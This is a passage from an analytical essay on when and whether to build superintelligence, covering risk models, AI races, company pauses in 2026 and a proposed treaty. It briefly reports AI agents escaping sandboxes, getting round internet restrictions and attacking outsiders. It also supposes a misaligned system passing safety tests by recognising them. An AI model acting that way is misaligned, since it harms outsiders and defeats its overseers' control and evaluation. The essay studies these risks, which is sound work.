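This advice depends on the system staying harmless during the pause. In Bostrom's model, the superintelligence itself can cause a catastrophe only at launch. He also considers that weaker AI might meanwhile make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and finds that this shortens the best pause. But in 2026, unreleased models broke out of their sandboxes and attacked outsiders while their makers were still training and testing them. Someone who takes these incidents seriously has less reason to hurry towards the stage where researchers study a superintelligence in a laboratory.

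Bostrom's model of testing is also optimistic. He assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so repeated failures tend to expose dangerous systems. But a misaligned system that recognised the tests could pass them all, and its makers would launch it sooner because of the results.

He is much less confident about real pauses than about the ideal one. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If computer chips keep improving during a pause, AI may advance in a sudden jump when it ends. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, and research might move to less careful developers.

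### Whether wealth is worth the risk

Superintelligence might make people rich as well as long-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out how much risk of extinction that wealth could justify. He supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. He acknowledges that he made up the 1%.

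Economists infer the value of a year of life from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. For an average American it is about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained from growth, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, though, their lives become more valuable compared with further growth. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

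How soon that happens depends on how much people benefit from extra money. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life then rises from six to ten times consumption only after consumption has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three. But if the risk were 2% a year, it would cost 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never use the AI.

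Most people probably care less about their tenth doubling of income than about their first. Economists measure this with a risk-aversion number, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When it is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap. People should then stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. When it is 3, they should accept a risk of only about 2%.

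Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Someone with a risk aversion of 2 gains little from infinite consumption, because she is already fairly close to her maximum well-being. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year matters much more to her. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money, and she can weigh them directly against the years she might lose.

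So the case for taking large risks rests almost entirely on the hope of much longer lives. Someone with ordinary attitudes to money who expects superintelligence to bring wealth but no great advance in medicine should accept a risk of catastrophe of only a few per cent. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put that risk at 10 per cent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. They imagine a planner who acts on everyone's behalf and has a realistic aversion to risk. She would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and if she couldn't eliminate it, she might prefer not to develop the technology. She would decide differently about development only if well-being could rise without limit, and even then she would pay a lot for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world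 spends far too little on safety.

Jones's figures show why the amounts are so large. Jones values a 40-year-old American's remaining life at about $10 million, so removing one percentage point of risk would be worth about $100,000 to each such person. Economists derive these values from much smaller risks, and most people couldn't pay $100,000, but even a tenth of that would add up to a huge sum across a country.

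Bostrom's model also supports spending more on safety, which people can agree on even if they disagree about when to launch. With an initial risk of 50%, if the extra spending made the risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10%, the average person's chance of reaching the long life would rise from 64% to 88%.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

So far these calculations have mostly taken the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist later. Bostrom himself took that view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and showed that even a very long delay to a technology can be right if it lowers existential risk.

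Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A delay of 1,000 years would lose a millionth of that future, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, which is 10,000 times as much. On this view, deaths during the delay are still bad, but extinction would be worse because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

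Delay isn't free even on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), which compares this background danger with the danger of the launch. The best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background danger. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence wipes out humanity. Waiting raises the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *p*, at a proportional rate of *sp*/(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to *h* gives

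*p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's threshold, but it uses humanity's chance of dying out instead of an individual's chance of dying. An average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose humanity's yearly chance of dying out is 0.1%. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait until it is just under 1%, which takes about 38 years instead of 9.4.

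The best impersonal argument for hurrying is therefore that humanity is already in great danger. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and defend against engineered diseases. Bostrom also cites the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that we may be living in a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period. If the background danger were 1% a year, the best wait in the example would fall to about 17 years.

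But a danger is a reason to hurry only if superintelligence would reduce it. And if the survivors could rebuild, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would carry less weight in this calculation than we would give it.

The impersonal view doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the distant future more weight and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption but no change in death rates, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% for someone with a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Jones explains the rise with a simple case. If the number of births each year stays the same and everyone's lifespan doubles, the population eventually doubles and stays doubled, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50% for that.

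This need not contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, because Jones compares using the technology now with never using it. If people could have the same longer lives in 50 years at a much lower risk, a planner who cares about the next million years would wait. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk is still falling.

Both views can lead to conclusions that few people would want to act on. In the year 1400, the person-affecting view could have justified taking an elixir with a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life. If people had taken it and died, nobody since would have been born. The impersonal view led Bostrom to claim in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives, and Häggström was alarmed by the thought of politicians taking that literally.

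Many people care about future generations, but less than about themselves and their families. Even such modest concern is enough to undo much of the case for haste. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adjusted the paper's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait cut their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but it also cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

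### Whose lives and whose years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage a rush towards superintelligence, which he regards as abhorrent. His first objection is that the paper considers only people alive today. Bostrom says plainly that he has set future people aside and that his results don't amount to a policy. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom defend a reckless conclusion while denying that he holds it, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom admits in his introduction to the online version that the other half "might never get done", which does little to reassure Häggström.

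Bostrom defends his approach by arguing that ethics is complicated, so it helps to work out what one consideration implies before combining it with others. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and he states his assumption in the title. But he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without saying that this depends on the assumption, so a reader who remembers only that sentence will miss it.

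Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts well-being and largely ignores what people want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. This leaves out anyone who, like Häggström, cares about generations that don't exist yet. Häggström expects that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question mad. He has no survey to support this, but it seems a fair guess about many people. His third complaint, that Bostrom never mentions consent, raises a separate question about who is entitled to take the risk.

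The averages in these models also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die, as well as for the chance that everyone does. In the simple calculation, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. A reader pointed out that nearly everyone would find the killing monstrous, yet the 97% chance of extinction is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it probably leaves no survivors. Bostrom replied with two considerations that the calculation leaves out. Deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

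The benefits of success may also be unequal. Suppose only 1% of people can get the new medicine, while the rest keep their 40 years. Average life expectancy after success would be 53.6 years, so launching raises the average if the risk is below 25%. But 99% of people would face a risk of death and get nothing in return.

Even if everyone got the medicine, people of different ages would want different launch dates, as Bostrom recognises. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with about nine years left should be willing to launch once it has fallen to 51%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. She would lose almost no life expectancy by waiting a few years, so if she cares only about how long she lives, she should wait for as long as the risk keeps falling and she stays that healthy.

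Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. He suspects that the opposite view, that a person who has lived for 70 years has already had a full life, confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the old have had enough of life. But the argument for helping the poor works only if they get the medicine a superintelligence develops, and whoever controls the superintelligence may have little reason to share it.

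Some outcomes could also be worse than death. Another reader suggested that powerful people might align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A 1% chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good would cancel out 14 good years on average, about a third of what people now have left. But a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case failure would be less bad than it is in the models.

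### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison is most persuasive if the operation is the patient's only hope. But ordinary medicine might also slow ageing, perhaps with the help of AI systems that are good at biology but far from superintelligent. Several readers complained that the main calculations omit this possibility.

A small chance of such a breakthrough barely changes the simplest calculation. Suppose medicine has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years without superintelligence. Their life expectancy is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400, or 176 years, and the limit on the risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to 49%.

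A breakthrough that people can count on has a larger effect on the best launch date. If medicine cut the average death rate from 2.5% to 0.25% a year, and the launch risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 32 years instead of 9.4. By then the risk would be below 2%. Bostrom agrees that a coming breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting decades, but he doubts that weaker AI will produce one quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. In his more detailed model, even a sudden fall in the death rate lengthens the pause only modestly when people discount the future at 3% a year, since most of the safety progress comes early. At a discount rate of 1.5%, some of the waits become much longer.

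Ageing research complements ordinary safety research, because each year that medicine adds to people's lives gives them more time to make superintelligence safer. A failed drug trial also doesn't endanger the whole world the way launching a superintelligence does.

One reader of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommended cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. A 1% chance of another 1,400 years is worth 14 years on average, and taking it puts nobody else at risk. Bostrom replied that there is at least a somewhat decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, yet almost nobody signs up. He blames social obstacles, including the prospect of people waking up cut off from everyone they knew. Perhaps most people also care less about a remote chance of a very long life than his arithmetic assumes.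 If so, his arithmetic overstates the risk they would accept from a superintelligence.

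## Whether it is safer for careful researchers to build it first

Humanity can't postpone superintelligence as easily as the patient in Bostrom's comparison can postpone her operation, because several companies and governments might each build one, and if one of them waits, the others can still go ahead. Many people who take the danger seriously have concluded that they should build it themselves before somebody less careful does.

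### The builders' case

Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Seven months later they helped found OpenAI. Musk was at least as worried about Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won.

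The public version was gentler. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, it wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added that campaigning for safety wouldn't be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge. It also promised that if another careful project with good values came close to success first, it would stop competing and help. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

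Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, bases its case more on the needs of safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers have to work on the most advanced models, because the worst problems may appear only in systems that are nearly as capable as people, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, experimenting on them may also be the only way to show this convincingly. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly says that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

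Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic can in such ways make the whole industry less dangerous than it would be without the company. Amodei accepts the weak claim, since he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but he thinks good choices can make them very small.

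### When joining helps

We can turn the builders' argument into a test. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the risk of catastrophe if the careful team stays out. If it joins, it has a chance *q* of being first, in which case the risk is *c*. Otherwise a rival is first, and the risk is *r*. The overall risk after joining is *qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*, which is lower than *r*<sub>0</sub> when

*q*(*r* − *c*) > *r* − *r*<sub>0</sub>.

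The left side is the chance that a careful team wins instead of a careless one, multiplied by the benefit of that outcome. The right side is the danger the team adds by joining, for instance by making its rivals hurry to stay ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30% if the team stays out. If it joins and finishes first, the risk falls to 20%, but if it joins and a rival finishes first, the risk rises to 35%. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if the team has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first. With a 25% chance, the overall risk rises to about 31%, and with a 50% chance, it falls to 27.5%.

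The result changes a good deal if we alter the other numbers. In this table the risk without the team is always 30%.

| | Team's own risk | Rivals' risk | Overall risk if *q* is 25% | Overall risk if *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 20% | 35% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| The race makes the team less careful | 30% | 35% | 33.8% | 32.5% |
| The team makes its rivals more careful | 20% | 28% | 26% | 24% |

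If Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, joining makes rivals safer and is worthwhile even for a team that never comes first. If joining mainly speeds everyone up, it is worthwhile only for a team that is likely to win and much safer than its rivals. Amodei himself thinks that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field.

Anthropic once tried to limit this acceleration. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally didn't publish research that would make AI more capable. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier. Whatever the leaders said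 in private, the early restraint didn't last, and the company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

OpenAI's founders heard a similar warning within weeks. In January 2016 someone who signed himself "Demis", presumably Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, told Musk that making AI openly available might increase the danger, according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails. Sutskever told his colleagues in reply that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

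Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate, so improving them isn't worth encouraging the race to superintelligence, especially if a company can set a good example from second place.

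It is also hard to know whether a team is the careful one. The people who estimate its risk usually want to build the system, and their rivals probably think they are the careful ones too. Amodei has dismissed much of the theoretical argument about power-seeking, saying that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory experience shows that a misaligned superintelligence would be harmless, Amodei should explain how. Häggström suspects that ambition is affecting Amodei's judgement.

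Anyone who accepts the strong claim, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does, has to reject the builders' argument. If the claim is true, a careful team is almost as dangerous as a careless one, so it matters very little which succeeds first.

The test also assumes that only the first superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose the careful team builds one first, with a 20% risk, and a rival then builds another with a 35% risk. The chance that both go well is 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%. The first system might help people defend themselves against the second. Its owners might instead prevent anyone else from building one, but then they would have the kind of power that makes a single winner frightening. Altman has compared advanced AI to Tolkien's ring of power, which makes people "do crazy things", and Euronews (2026) reports that his answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the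 ring. Sharing it may prevent a tyranny, but it gives up much of the protection that the careful team was supposed to provide by winning.

### Trading safety for speed

The risk a team poses probably depends on how hard its rivals are competing. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has an ability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

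A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if the enmity is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, they all choose the same level of safety. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a small amount, *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more than losing, so it gains *des*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

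*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives more than that. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the enmity between the two teams falls to one half, the risk disappears.

In this version, adding a team either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. But when each team knows its own ability, an extra team can lower the risk slightly. With an enmity of 0.1 and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to three lowers the average risk from 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and so can be more careful.

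Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 4, so that ability matters more than cutting corners. The risk is zero if neither team knows anything about either team's ability, about 8% on average if each knows only its own, and about 23% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. With other numbers, the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own ability than when each knows both, but it is never highest when neither knows anything.

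When everyone's ability is public, the leading team's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win. If its lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, it runs an 80% risk of disaster.

The builders' argument can therefore help cause the danger they describe. A team with high enmity, meaning it would hate to see a rival succeed, has more reason to cut its own precautions. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is an example of such enmity, whether or not he is right about those states. A team that only thinks its rivals are careless also has some reason to hurry, but no reason to become more careless than they are.

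The trade-off is more complicated for real companies, because their safety work can attract employees and customers, as Amodei says, and governments can punish recklessness. The model is more useful for identifying which changes make a race more dangerous than for predicting how dangerous it is.

A race between countries brings other dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the United States might lose, or that a race might start a war. A country that feared its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. They don't think China appears bent on racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American government that races because it expects China to do the same may cause China to start racing.

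### The most optimistic team decides

A superintelligence might be built too soon even if nobody were racing to build it first. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, and that person is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value.

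Suppose five companies could each launch a superintelligence, but would do so only if they thought the risk of catastrophe was 5% or less. They estimate the risk at 3%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The company with the 3% estimate launches, even though the median estimate is 15% and the other four would wait. A company like that could easily recruit researchers who also think the risk is low, since a quarter of those in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less.

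The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one will launch by mistake. If launching is a bad idea and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% for five companies (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) and 88% for twenty. This assumes they make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would stay at 10%.

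Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by following a vote. Someone who finds nobody else willing to act should also suspect that he has made a mistake. A builder can answer that if he holds back, the next most optimistic company will go ahead. That may be true, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Musk has given a similar reason for taking part. But this argument is a better reason to seek a joint decision than to trust one's own estimate. If every member has a veto, joint decisions have the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member decides.

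### Promises and pauses in 2026

The careful companies weakened two of their most important promises in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to what the race model predicts, since only a team that is ahead can be careful without falling behind. In April OpenAI published new principles that, according to Euronews, dropped its promise to step aside for a safer project.

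The companies did stop some work later in the year, after their agents had attacked outsiders. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

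These pauses show that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals. But they came after something had gone wrong, and the August ones lasted only weeks. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

Amodei's view of slowing down changed during the year. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple and authoritarian countries would carry on. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

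He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his three-part plan, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first part has produced the best evidence so far for a Race to the Top. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI has since let some in,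 though perhaps with less access than Altman promised.

METR and Apollo Research study the most advanced models without owning any, which weakens the argument that safety researchers must build such models to study them. But they depend on the companies that build them for access, and they can't train a different kind of model to see whether it is safer.

There was less progress on slowing AI research. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold what they developed. Withholding it would protect outsiders from a dangerous release but not from accidents during the research. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American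 dominance.

*Global Times* had some reason for its suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Without such measures, an American slowdown would be short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates in its draft treaty that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei's extra year or two would require either a longer American lead or China's cooperation, and trying to extend the lead may make China less willing to cooperate.

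On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies would police themselves. An auditor can tell the public that a company has broken its commitments, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop.

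In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation do more. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wants laws to control the pace of the most advanced AI and set speed limits that prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

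That promise depends on Anthropic recognising the evidence in time. In 2023 the company described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. It warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It therefore resolved to act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That resolution is hard to reconcile with a policy of continuing until the company is convinced that safety is impossible.

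Later in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. He urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" and to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who noted that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Fithian suggested that companies immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates an agreement with China.

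### Stopping by agreement

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition but didn't explain how one would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty describes one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in total arithmetic operations. Anyone could carry out a run of up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be banned. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

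Inspectors would mainly count chips. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, since nobody can see from outside how capable a program is. But training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

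A rough calculation shows why the limit is so small. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden group of 1,600 would take about a week. Inspectors would therefore need to find even fairly small groups, and the draft proposes doing so using supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

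The limit could also fail because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fit under the limit in less than seven years. The draft therefore also restricts some research. These restrictions are probably its weakest part, since people can work on an algorithm without a data centre, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informants. The restrictions would also give governments a reason to watch scientists, and the draft admits that it creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

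A country might sign and then cheat. The draft provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting a forbidden project, though disrupting a nuclear power's project could be very dangerous. But a halt doesn't have to be perfect to be safer than a race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% if somebody secretly breaks the halt, but researchers eventually reduce it to 5% if the halt holds. If the halt has a one in five chance of failing, the overall risk is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. The risk is 27.5% in the more favourable version of the first example, where the careful team joins the race. With these invented numbers, the halt is safer unless its chance of failing is above about 41%. Someone who expects cheating to be easy, or doubts that researchers would learn much during the halt, will come to a different conclusion.

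A halt also has drawbacks when it works. The draft acknowledges that people would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. The greatest harm may be the deaths, during a long delay, of people an aligned superintelligence could have saved. The draft argues that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than all of these, and that governments require strict precautions against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

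Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the United States has federal safety rules. If the institute's estimate is right, a law that bound only American companies would gain about six months unless other countries followed. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about extinction and that it is too early to give up on international policy. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is far less than a treaty, but it would give them some practice in sharing information about dangerous systems.

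A halt is easiest to verify while training an advanced model still takes thousands of expensive chips. That may not last, because chips are spreading and AI systems that improve themselves could make training much cheaper. Governments that wait for proof that they need a halt may find they can no longer enforce one.

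## Who may accept the risk, and how much is acceptable

Anyone who writes a treaty, a law or a company policy on superintelligence has to decide, at least roughly, how much risk is too much. Few people in the debate have named a figure, but Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, did so in 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI.

### Aaronson's two per cent

Aaronson calls the highest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", after the scholar in the legend who trades his soul for knowledge. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he puts his own at perhaps 2%, "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions". Häggström takes this to mean that someone with a Faust parameter of 2% wouldn't consider a smaller chance of extinction a good enough reason to stop developing AI.

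Aaronson accepts so much risk because he thinks humanity is in danger anyway. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. Advanced AI might save us from some of these.

The strength of this reason depends on how much protection AI would give. If other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century and a superintelligence would halve it, humanity's chance of surviving is 90% without it and (1 − *p*) × 95% with it, where *p* is the chance that building it ends humanity. Building it improves the odds of survival if *p* is below about 5%. If it would only lower the other dangers from 10% to 9%, the limit falls to about 1%. Aaronson's 2% is within the range these guesses give, though people who could get the same protection by waiting for a safer system should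 accept less.

Aaronson's 2% was the most risk he would accept, though some readers took it for a forecast. When Mowshowitz pressed him, he put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% too, right at his limit. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". He later joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had got his forecast by taking the geometric mean (about 2.2%) of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which everyone else might.

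### Multiplying small chances by everyone

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes. The passenger would refuse, because the jump has a 1% chance of killing her, her family and the driver. She wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of a fatal crash, which is far less dangerous than crossing a street. A risk that small must also be acceptable when releasing an AI model, so the limit is somewhere above that.

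One in a million might seem low enough. But with eight billion people at risk,

10<sup>−6</sup> × 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000,

so a company that takes this risk kills 8,000 people on average. Häggström thinks that is a great many deaths for one product. He still won't declare the risk forbidden on the strength of this calculation, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses at all.

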